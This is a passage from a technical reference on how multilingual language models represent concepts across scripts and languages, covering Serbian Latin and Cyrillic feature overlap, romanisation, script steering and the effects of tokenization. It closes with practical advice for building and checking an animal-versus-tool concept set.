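| 1B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, the features of the same sentence in two scripts overlapped about as much as those of two unrelated sentences in Serbian Latin, which scored 0.49, so the features depended heavily on the script. In the largest model, the overlap for the same sentence in two scripts was 0.44 higher than for unrelated sentences. Each model has its own autoencoders, and differences between them may explain some of the trend.

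### Separate tests of script, language, wording and meaning

A larger study followed three months later. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 professionally translated sentences and added Russian, which made it possible to vary the language while keeping the Cyrillic script. Native speakers checked the machine-written paraphrases and corrected 29% of the Serbian ones. The averages over all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B were:

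| What changes | Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Everything except meaning | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |

Unrelated English and Russian sentences overlapped by only 0.13, so the 0.39 overlap reflects a good deal of shared meaning. The overlap for meaning peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The overlap for script stayed high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the output.

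The figure for language may be inflated, because Russian and Serbian are related and have many similar words. The 0.73 for script is not directly comparable with the 0.65 from the earlier study, which used different sentences and autoencoders with four times as many features. When Karne repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, script still had the highest average overlap, but it was only 0.48. The overlap for wording stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so its average was at most 0.08 lower. The evidence that script matters much less than wording therefore comes mainly from the larger Gemma models.

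### Features that miss Cyrillic

High average overlap doesn't mean that every feature works equally well in both scripts. Researchers often rely on short labels, such as "Olympic athletes", that a language model writes after reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Karne selected features that had a label about content and were active for both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The study then measured how often these features were inactive for other versions of the same sentence, in per cent:

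| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The features were selected using English and Russian, so the results favor those languages. The selection used neither Serbian script, so the comparison between the two is fair. At layer 53, features failed to respond to Serbian text 1.35 times as often when it was in Cyrillic as when it was in Latin script. This can't be just a general failure to respond to Cyrillic letters, because all the features had responded to Russian.

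Karne suggests that the model has seen less Serbian text in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Serbian makes up about 0.2–0.27% of web pages in a large public crawl, and the study cites an estimate that roughly 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The earlier study had assumed nearly equal use of the two scripts. Unequal training is a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it by varying the training text.

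A miss also doesn't show that the model has lost the concept. A feature counts as inactive when its activation falls below a threshold, and at layer 31 nearly 12% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds. A slightly weaker response to Cyrillic could make many of these count as inactive. Karne inspected 60 misses and found that the sentence contained the labelled concept, at least partly, in only 58% of them. In the other cases, the label didn't explain why the feature had responded to the English and Russian versions either. The miss rates therefore measure how consistently features respond to a sentence, which is not quite the same as how well they track a concept.

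### Romanised text and language-associated features

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They converted sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean into Latin letters (romanisation). They then looked for language-associated units, which are neurons or SAE features active mainly for one language or a few.

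For each unit, they measured how often it was active in each language and scaled these rates to sum to 1. If p(ℓ) is the share for language ℓ, the unit's entropy is

H = −Σ p(ℓ) log p(ℓ)

A unit's entropy ranges from 0, if it responds only to one language such as Hindi, to log 11 (about 2.4), if it responds equally to all 11 languages. Verma and colleagues kept units with low entropy and repeated the selection on the romanised texts.

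In Llama 3.2 1B, the units for a language's native script and those for its romanised form typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3. Romanised text also had almost no units in common with English, so the model wasn't just treating it as English. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi changed most of the units. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect.

Low overlap persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, even though they could translate romanised text reasonably well. Verma and colleagues conclude that models process different scripts in separate internal subspaces, and that this isn't due to a failure to understand the text.

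### Why the results differ

The main reason is probably that the studies count different features. Karne includes every feature active at the end of a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues include only units that distinguish languages. An ANIMAL feature that responds in every language has high entropy, so their method excludes it. For SAE features, they also require activity in at least 98% of the examples in some language. Even an ANIMAL feature that responded only to Hindi would fail that test, because most sentences are not about animals.

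Suppose a sentence activates 20 features in each of two scripts, 15 that are the same in both and five that identify the script. The union contains 25 features, so the overlap is 15/25 = 0.6, close to what Karne found. The overlap is zero among the features that identify the script, so one model can produce both results. In the additive formula, Verma and colleagues mostly measure the language offset. Taking a difference of means within one language and script removes that offset.

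Their intervention on neurons fits this reading. In Llama 3.2 1B, they took neurons that were language-associated only for native-script Hindi and replaced their activations with averages from English text. The model often stopped writing Hindi and continued in English. Doing the same to neurons selected for both native-script and romanised Hindi had little effect. The script-specific neurons evidently help determine the language and script of the output, but the result doesn't show that these neurons encode what a Hindi word means.

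Artificial spelling may also contribute, as Karne points out. Serbian has established spellings in both scripts, but automatic romanisation of other languages can produce forms that people rarely write. For example, a scholarly romanisation of Hindi मछली ("fish") is *machalī*, but people are more likely to type *machli*. Romanised Chinese is also more ambiguous than the original, because *shì* can stand for 是 ("to be"), 事 ("matter") or 市 ("city").

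The models also differ. Verma and colleagues present their main results for models of one and two billion parameters, and Karne found weaker agreement between scripts in small models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the separation persisted in the larger models that Verma and colleagues tested. They also applied their autoencoders to one component of each layer, while Karne applied them to the full hidden state. A researcher could test how much each difference matters by using both methods on the same model, with Serbian in its two scripts and Hindi in native, scholarly and everyday spelling.

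### Romanised fragments in the late layers

Logit-lens studies suggest that the Latin alphabet also plays a role when models write in other scripts. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 7B translate French *porte* ("door") into Hindi दरवाज़ा (*darwaza*). Between layers 20 and 29, the lens showed Latin-letter fragments such as *aza* before the Hindi characters appeared. They found similar fragments in other models and in languages such as Tamil, Georgian and Chinese.

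A romanised fragment counted as a match whenever the lens gave it a probability above 0.1. In the middle of a word, any part of the word's romanised form could count, so some matches may be accidental. Counting fragments of unrelated words in the same way would give a baseline.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found such Latin fragments when models converted words from one non-Latin script to another, such as Malayalam to Devanagari, the script of Hindi. They treat this as evidence that a researcher can decode the fragments, not that the fragments cause the output. Like the English words in Llama 2's middle layers, the fragments may score highly because of how hidden states relate to the output vectors, and the model could write Devanagari without depending on them. A stronger test would be to suppress the fragments in the late layers and check whether the model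 still produced the right characters.

More direct evidence for shared concepts comes from Saji and colleagues, who repeated the patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues with romanised source words. The patched concepts worked about as well as those from native-script words. As in the original experiments, patching is much like typing a different word into the prompt, so the result shows that the model can use a concept from either spelling, but not that the two spellings produce the same vectors.

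Gurgurov and colleagues also tested what controls the choice of script. For Hindi and Arabic, they subtracted the average hidden state for native-script sentences from the average for romanised ones and added the resulting vector at every layer. The model then answered a Hindi question written in Devanagari using Latin letters, with the meaning largely preserved. The average of the Hindi and Arabic vectors also pushed Russian, Greek and Thai output towards Latin letters. When they reversed the vector, French drifted towards Arabic script and Polish towards Cyrillic, so the direction seems to distinguish Latin from non-Latin scripts rather than one specific script from another.

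They then patched individual attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the outputs of five heads throughout generation switched the script from Latin to Devanagari for all 70 test prompts, while replacing those of five randomly chosen heads never did. Patching the same five heads also switched Devanagari to Latin for 77% of prompts. This shows that these heads can control the script, but not that the model normally goes through romanised words before producing Hindi.

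Gurgurov and colleagues describe Latin as the model's default script, but their evidence for this is weaker, because switching off the top ten heads changed Hindi output to Latin script for only 20% of prompts. The steering vector is the most important result for concept sets because it acts like a language offset for script, and a strong script offset is compatible with identical concept directions.

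### From active features to concept directions

Feature overlap between sentences is only indirect evidence about directions such as ANIMAL minus TOOL. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢ fᵢ

where b is a constant vector, fᵢ the direction of feature i and aᵢ its activation. The difference between the average animal and the average tool is then approximately

d ≈ Σ [āᵢ(animals) − āᵢ(tools)] fᵢ

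A feature that is equally active for both categories cancels out, even though it counts towards the Jaccard similarity. The similarity also does not depend on how strongly each feature is active.

Suppose that every word activates 20 features with equal strength. Eight are general features, eight belong to the individual word and four to its category. The table shows two invented ways in which the Serbian scripts could share them, assuming that the features have perpendicular directions:

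| Features that both scripts share | Overlap, same word | Overlap, an animal and a tool | True category directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and individual | 16/24 = 0.67 | 8/32 = 0.25 | Perpendicular |
| Category only | 4/36 = 0.11 | 0/40 = 0 | Identical |

The first case resembles Karne's results of 0.58 and 0.28, but the scripts share no category direction. In the second case, the scripts share a category direction despite a tiny overlap. The studies of Serbian sentences make shared directions more plausible, but researchers still have to measure them.

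A test of word-level directions should use the hidden state of the word itself, because the hidden state at the end of a sentence summarises everything before it. In a sentence about a dog chasing a ball, that final state may activate features for animals, toys and movement.

### Animals and tools in both Serbian scripts

The concept set from earlier in this reference can supply such a test. The researcher puts each Serbian word into *Ovo je ___* ("This is a ___") and its Cyrillic version, Ово је ___, and computes ANIMAL minus TOOL in each script. The script offset cancels in both directions. Using the same words in the two scripts would bring back the repeated-item effect, so the researcher should divide the animals and tools into two halves and calculate

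S = cos(d₁(Latin), d₂(Cyrillic)) / √[cos(d₁(Latin), d₂(Latin)) × cos(d₁(Cyrillic), d₂(Cyrillic))]

Here d₁ and d₂ are the directions from the two halves, and each cosine is an average over many such splits. The denominator is the highest cosine we can expect given how reliable the directions are, so S should be about 1 if script has no effect on the category direction.

Six animals and six tools are too few for this. With the invented variances from the section on estimation, three words per category in each half would give an expected within-script cosine of 0.38, and ten would give 0.67. The set should therefore have at least 20 words in each category.

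English and Russian can help to explain a difference between the scripts. Serbian Latin shares its alphabet with English, and Serbian Cyrillic shares most of its letters with Russian. These are invented cosines, after correction for reliability:

| Explanation | English and Serbian Latin | English and Serbian Cyrillic | Russian and Serbian Latin | Russian and Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
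| Script has no effect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A shared script raises agreement | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The model represents Serbian Cyrillic less well | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With English alone, the last two explanations would look the same. Russian distinguishes between them because it should agree better with Serbian Cyrillic only if a shared script helps.

Some words need replacing for the comparison with Russian. Паук ("spider"), пчела ("bee"), коза ("goat"), лопата ("shovel") and метла ("broom") have the same spelling and meaning in both languages, so the model might process the Serbian words as Russian. Splitting the list between the two languages doesn't solve this, because the Serbian half could still yield a Russian direction. Better choices include веверица ("squirrel"), which is белка in Russian, and лептир ("butterfly"), which is бабочка.

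A value of S near 1 would show that switching between these two alphabets leaves the direction intact. It wouldn't rule out an effect of Chinese characters, which represent words or parts of words rather than individual sounds.

To see whether the model uses the shared direction, the researcher can repeat the earlier steering test, adding the direction from Latin-script words while the model continues the Cyrillic prompt У штали је ("In the barn there is"). Animal names written in Latin letters need a separate count. Adding the Cyrillic direction instead shows how strong the effect should be if the two scripts are interchangeable.

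## Effects of tokenization

Switching Serbian from Latin to Cyrillic letters also changes how a tokenizer splits the words, so an apparent effect of script may come partly from tokenization. A tokenizer's vocabulary consists mostly of strings that are common in its training text, so English words are often single tokens, while words in other languages are more often split. The usual measure of this is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. With the tokenizer of Gemma 3 27B, Karne found a fertility of 1.24 for 300 English sentences and 1.88 for their Russian translations. The Serbian translations had a fertility of 1.98 in Latin script and 2.26 in Cyrillic, about 14% more for the same words.

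### One token in English, several elsewhere

In the antonym experiments by Opiełka and colleagues, Llama 3.1 could write *sweet* as a single token, but the French answers appeared only as the fragments *su* and *dou*, apparently from *sucré* and *doux*. *Languages Are Modalities* (Agarwal and Gupta, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 1B split an English sentence into 16 tokens and the same sentence in Khmer into 104. Written in Latin letters, the Khmer took 35 tokens, so most of the increase came from the script.

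Computers usually store a Khmer character as three bytes, and this tokenizer often splits those bytes across several tokens. It averaged 1.7 tokens per character for the Khmer sentence. At that rate, the Khmer word for "dog", ឆ្កែ, which is stored as four characters, would take about seven tokens. Khmer and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so researchers often report tokens per sentence for such languages instead of fertility (tokens per word).

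### Which position holds the concept

A word split into seven tokens has seven hidden states at every layer. In a text-generating model, the hidden states at the earlier tokens can contain at most a guess about the whole word, so researchers often use the last token's hidden state (last-token pooling). The alternative is to average the hidden states of all the word's tokens (mean pooling).

Mean pooling can make the same concept look different across languages when the tokenizer splits words into more pieces in one language than in another. Suppose that a word's last token has a concept vector of length 1, and that each earlier token has an unrelated vector of length 1, with all these vectors mutually perpendicular. The average over k tokens then has a cosine of 1/√k with the concept vector. If *dog* is one token and its Khmer equivalent is seven, their cosine is only 0.38, although their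 last tokens match perfectly. The unrelated vectors partly cancel in a category direction, such as animals versus tools, if the fragments of animal words don't differ systematically from those of tool words.

Last-token pooling has the opposite weakness, because a word's ending can correlate with its category. Serbian *lisica* ("fox") and *veverica* ("squirrel") share the ending *-ica*, while *odvijač* ("screwdriver") has *-ač*, which is common in names for tools. If the tokenizer splits off these endings, the last tokens of animal and tool names already have different vectors before the model's first layer.

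Karne compared ways of pooling sparse-autoencoder features across the tokens of a sentence. Last-token and mean pooling ranked the effects of script, wording, language and meaning in the same order, but the mean-pooling results varied erratically between layers. Taking each feature's maximum over the tokens was uninformative because nearly all the overlaps were close to 1. These results support last-token pooling for sentences in a text generator, but they may not apply to single words. Mean pooling is also easier to justify in an encoder such as NLLB-200's, where every token can attend to the whole word.

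### Ambiguous first tokens

Splitting also complicates the scoring of a model's answers. Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, which is quick but can give credit for the wrong word. If a tokenizer splits both *marteau* ("hammer") and *marmotte* ("marmot") after *mar*, a high probability for *mar* could mean a tool or an animal. The researcher should multiply the probabilities of all the tokens:

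P(*marteau*) = P(*mar*) × P(*teau* | *mar*)

Words with more tokens have more factors, so these products are safest to compare between alternatives in the same language.

In Chinese, the fragments of a word can reveal its category. A tokenizer that has no token for a character may split it into three bytes. The characters 狗 ("dog"), 狐 ("fox") and 狼 ("wolf") have the same first two bytes, because the standard encoding puts characters with the same radical, or component, close together. The same is true of 锤 ("hammer"), 锯 ("saw") and 锹 ("shovel"). With such a tokenizer, a score based on the first byte would be the same for 狗 and 狼. The shared bytes could also affect the Chinese ANIMAL-minus-TOOL direction but not the English one, which would lower the agreement between them.

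### What a single-token filter keeps

Researchers can avoid these problems by keeping only words that are single tokens in every language, but how many concepts remain depends on the languages. In the set that Wendler and colleagues used for Llama 2, only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, so this filter would have left one concept.

The words that pass the single-token filter are also unrepresentative. They tend to be short and common, and some are single tokens only because English uses the same string. A model probably represents such words better than rare ones, so the filter can make the model's concepts look more universal than they are. It can also unbalance the categories. If most of the animal words pass but only the most common tool words do, the filter has changed which tools the direction describes.

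Methods based on unembedding vectors must exclude words that split into several tokens. Nguyen and Leng object that some concepts don't correspond to any token. For example, "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token makes it false. Their method uses hidden states from whole prompts, so researchers can keep split words, but they must again choose which token position to use.

### Cognates and loanwords

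*Zebra* is spelled the same in English and in Serbian written in Latin script, so a model given only the word starts from the same token vectors in both languages. Similarity between the model's representations could therefore come from the spelling, even though it looks like evidence of a shared concept. Cognates (related words such as English *cat* and French *chat*) can produce a weaker version of this effect if they share some tokens.

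Mathewson measured how similarly NLLB-200 represents loanwords across languages, using 60 international words such as *coffee*, *radio* and *internet* in 39 languages. Their translations had an average raw cosine of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the 101 Swadesh concepts. Their spelling overlap was also higher, at 0.26 compared with 0.13. When Mathewson replaced the loanwords with 60 other nouns, including *hammer*, *basket* and *spider*, the overlap fell to 0.13 and the cosine to 0.78.

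Mathewson attributes the high similarity of loanwords to their shared spelling. That is plausible, but *internet* and *hotel* also mean nearly the same thing everywhere and appear in similar kinds of text. Serbian could help separate these explanations because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and *zebra* and зебра are the same word with no character codes in common. If switching to Cyrillic lowers the similarity to English more for *zebra* than for a native word such as *konj* ("horse"), the shared tokens probably matter.

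Loanwords can bias a set of animals and tools if they are all in one category. Names of exotic animals, such as *zebra*, *panda* and *koala*, are similar in many languages, while hand tools usually have native names. The animal averages would then reflect tokens shared across languages, and so would the ANIMAL-minus-TOOL directions.

### Fertility and core nouns

Within the Swadesh list, Mathewson found little effect of spelling or length. Across 92 languages that use the Latin alphabet, spelling overlap explained 1.2% of the variation in how similar a concept's translations were. Fertility, the number of tokens per word, explained 3.7% (p = 0.055), and word length explained almost none. Languages rarely borrow Swadesh words, so spelling overlap varies little across the list, and its weak effect here doesn't contradict the result for loanwords. Pronouns also obscure any effect of fertility,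 because they have few tokens but differ in meaning between languages. When Mathewson controlled for fertility and word length, semantic category became a stronger predictor of similarity.

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, mattered much more when Mathewson compared 52 concrete nouns from the Swadesh list with the 60 other nouns. After three principal components were removed, the average cosine between translations was 0.75 for the Swadesh nouns and 0.65 for the others. But the Swadesh nouns were also split into fewer tokens, averaging 1.73 compared with 2.21 for the others. In a regression that included fertility and spelling overlap, fertility strongly predicted similarity, but being on the Swadesh list no longer did (p = 0.51).

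Mathewson concludes that the core nouns have an advantage because they are compact. The regression didn't include word frequency, which could still be the underlying cause, since tokenizers tend to give common words their own tokens and models see those words more often. Mathewson also averaged over each word's tokens, so repeating the analysis with another pooling method would show whether the averaging itself penalizes words with more tokens.

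Either way, the result matters for a direction such as ANIMAL minus TOOL, because *dog*, *fish* and *bird* are on the Swadesh list, while *hammer* and *axe* are among the other nouns. A direction estimated from these words might partly point from words with many tokens to words with few, possibly in every language.

### Token counts in the two Serbian studies

Karne's study of 30 sentences and the later study of 300 both checked whether differences in token count explain the feature overlap between the scripts. Their counts look contradictory:

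| | 30 sentences | 300 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Everyday and abstract topics; 7–13 words in English | News, children's textbooks and travel guides; about 21 words in English |
| Extra tokens in Cyrillic | 1–2 on average | 5.4 on average, ranging from −3 to 19 |
| Correlation with feature overlap | 0.055 (p = 0.188) | −0.172 (p = 0.003) |

The tokenizer is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, because both used Gemma 3 models. Most of the difference comes from sentence length. In the larger study, Cyrillic added about 0.27 tokens per Serbian word, which would be roughly 2.4 tokens in a nine-word sentence. The news and travel texts also contain more names and technical terms, which tokenizers tend to split into more pieces.

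The correlation in the smaller study is hard to interpret. With 30 independent sentence pairs, a correlation of 0.055 would have a p-value of about 0.77. At that correlation, a p-value of 0.188 requires about 570 points, which suggests that the calculation pooled results for the same pairs across many models and layers. Those points are not independent, and differences between models and layers could hide a relationship within a single model or layer.

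The larger study gives better evidence. Token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap, and Karne concludes that tokenization does not drive the results. But that conclusion is too broad, because a correlation with token count can miss several kinds of effect:

- If splitting lowered the overlap by 0.1 for every sentence, regardless of the number of extra tokens, the correlation would be zero.
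- Two spellings can have the same number of tokens but different fragments, one of which may be much more informative than the other.
- Longer sentences tend to have larger differences in token count, so the correlation partly reflects sentence length.
- Both studies used the hidden state at the end of the sentence, by which point the model may have recovered from the splitting of individual words.
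- The larger study averaged the overlap over all layers, which could dilute an effect in the early ones.

### Changing only the tokenizer

Changing the tokenization is a stronger test. Agarwal and Gupta bypassed Llama 3.2 1B's tokenizer by using a separate multilingual encoder to turn Khmer sentences into vectors for the model. Their system found the right English translation among 1,024 candidates 45.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a version they had trained further on ordinary Khmer tokens. They attribute most of the gain to avoiding fragmentation. However, the encoder had its own multilingual training, and they trained the connection between the encoder and Llama specifically to match translations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

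Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, isolated the effect of tokenization. They trained 39 models of about one billion parameters, each on one or two languages. The single-language models used English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese, and the bilingual models used English plus one of the others. The tokenizers all had about 64,000 tokens but were built from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages has more tokens for each, so it splits their words into fewer pieces.

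A pair of translated sentences counted as aligned if each sentence's vector was more similar to its translation's than to any other candidate's. Tokenizers that covered fewer languages clearly raised alignment in layers 0 to 8 of the 16-layer models, while the later layers were already well aligned with every tokenizer. For English and German, the first layer to align at least 90% of the pairs was layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and layer 10 with the two-language one. However, French alignment changed little between the 20-language and five-language tokenizers, and Chinese alignment fell between the five-language and two-language ones.

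With less splitting, a model also trains on more text for the same number of tokens, which could improve alignment by itself. When von Rad and colleagues adjusted for model quality, about three quarters of the effect remained. Low agreement on a concept set in an early layer may therefore show only that the model needs more layers to assemble a split word. A comparison of English and Serbian at the same early layer could find different directions even if they match in later layers.

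The models with two-language tokenizers also shared more of their factual knowledge between languages. Von Rad and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured how much this damaged the answer in the other. They subtracted the damage from switching off neurons for an unrelated fact, then divided the result by the corresponding damage from switching off the second language's own neurons. With the 419-language tokenizer, this ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With two-language tokenizers, French reached 0.56 and Arabic 0.33, while the ratio for Chinese hardly changed.

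Transfer, however, did not improve. It measures how much adding a second language helps a model predict text in the first. If L is the prediction error on the target language, the score is

(L(one language) − L(two languages)) / L(one language)

Both models have read the same amount of text in the target language, and a positive score means that the second language helped. These are the averages over the four language pairs, in per cent:

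| Languages covered by the tokenizer | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19 | −2.76 |
| 20 | −0.69 | −3.08 |
| 5 | −0.68 | −2.43 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −2.29 |

The differences between tokenizers were not statistically significant in either direction. The tokenizers that covered fewer languages improved prediction overall, but they helped the one-language models about as much as the two-language ones. A small effect on transfer is still possible, because the confidence intervals for transfer from English extend nearly half a percentage point either way, almost as large as the average score of −0.55.

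The gap between scripts also remained. With every tokenizer, adding English helped French and made little difference to German, but hurt Arabic and Chinese. An unequal share of the vocabulary therefore doesn't explain the gap. The cause could be script or the closer relationship of French and German to English, and two languages on each side are too few to tell which. Von Rad and colleagues trained only one model per configuration and didn't estimate category directions, so the effect on ANIMAL minus TOOL is untested.

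### Checking a concept set

A researcher should first run the tokenizer on each word inside its carrier sentence, because a preceding space can change how the word is split. For each word, they should record the number of tokens, the tokens themselves, and any tokens it shares with its translations.

The next step is to match animals and tools on token count within each language. Matching across languages is rarely possible because, as Karne points out, even two scripts of one language can't have equal token counts unless the content changes. A pair that matches in English may not match in Serbian, so the researcher has to compare the average counts for animals and tools in every language. The researcher has to match word frequency at the same time, or they may balance the token counts by choosing common tools and rare animals.

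If the set has enough words, the researcher can also estimate one direction from single-token words and another from split words. If these directions differ within English, a difference between mostly unsplit English words and mostly split Serbian words is weak evidence that the languages themselves differ. Another comparison should leave out all words that share tokens with their translations.

A regression can use the words that are left. The researcher projects each French word onto the English direction, which they have estimated from other concepts, and fits

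projection = b₀ + b₁ × animal + b₂ × tokens + b₃ × length + b₄ × log frequency

where *animal* is 1 for animals and 0 for tools. If b₁ shrinks sharply when the other terms enter, the apparent category direction may partly reflect how the words are written or how common they are. Token count, length and frequency are closely related, so their separate coefficients will be unstable in a small set. A dozen words are far too few for this regression.

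The researcher should repeat the main comparison with last-token and mean pooling. A third option is the hidden state of the full stop in "This is a ___.", which comes after the whole word and is usually one token in every language. The fixed carrier sentence limits what else that state can contain. If the languages agree under only one of these methods, they should report that instead of choosing the method with the clearest result.

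Finally, the report should list the words that each filter removed, by language and category. In this invented example, the researcher keeps only single-token words:

| Words remaining | Animals | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 30 | 30 |
| Single token in English | 24 | 18 |
| Also a single token in French | 12 | 5 |
| Also a single token in Serbian Latin | 4 | 1 |

A cosine similarity computed from the last row would compare four animals with one tool, and a reader who saw only the original list of 60 concepts could not tell that.
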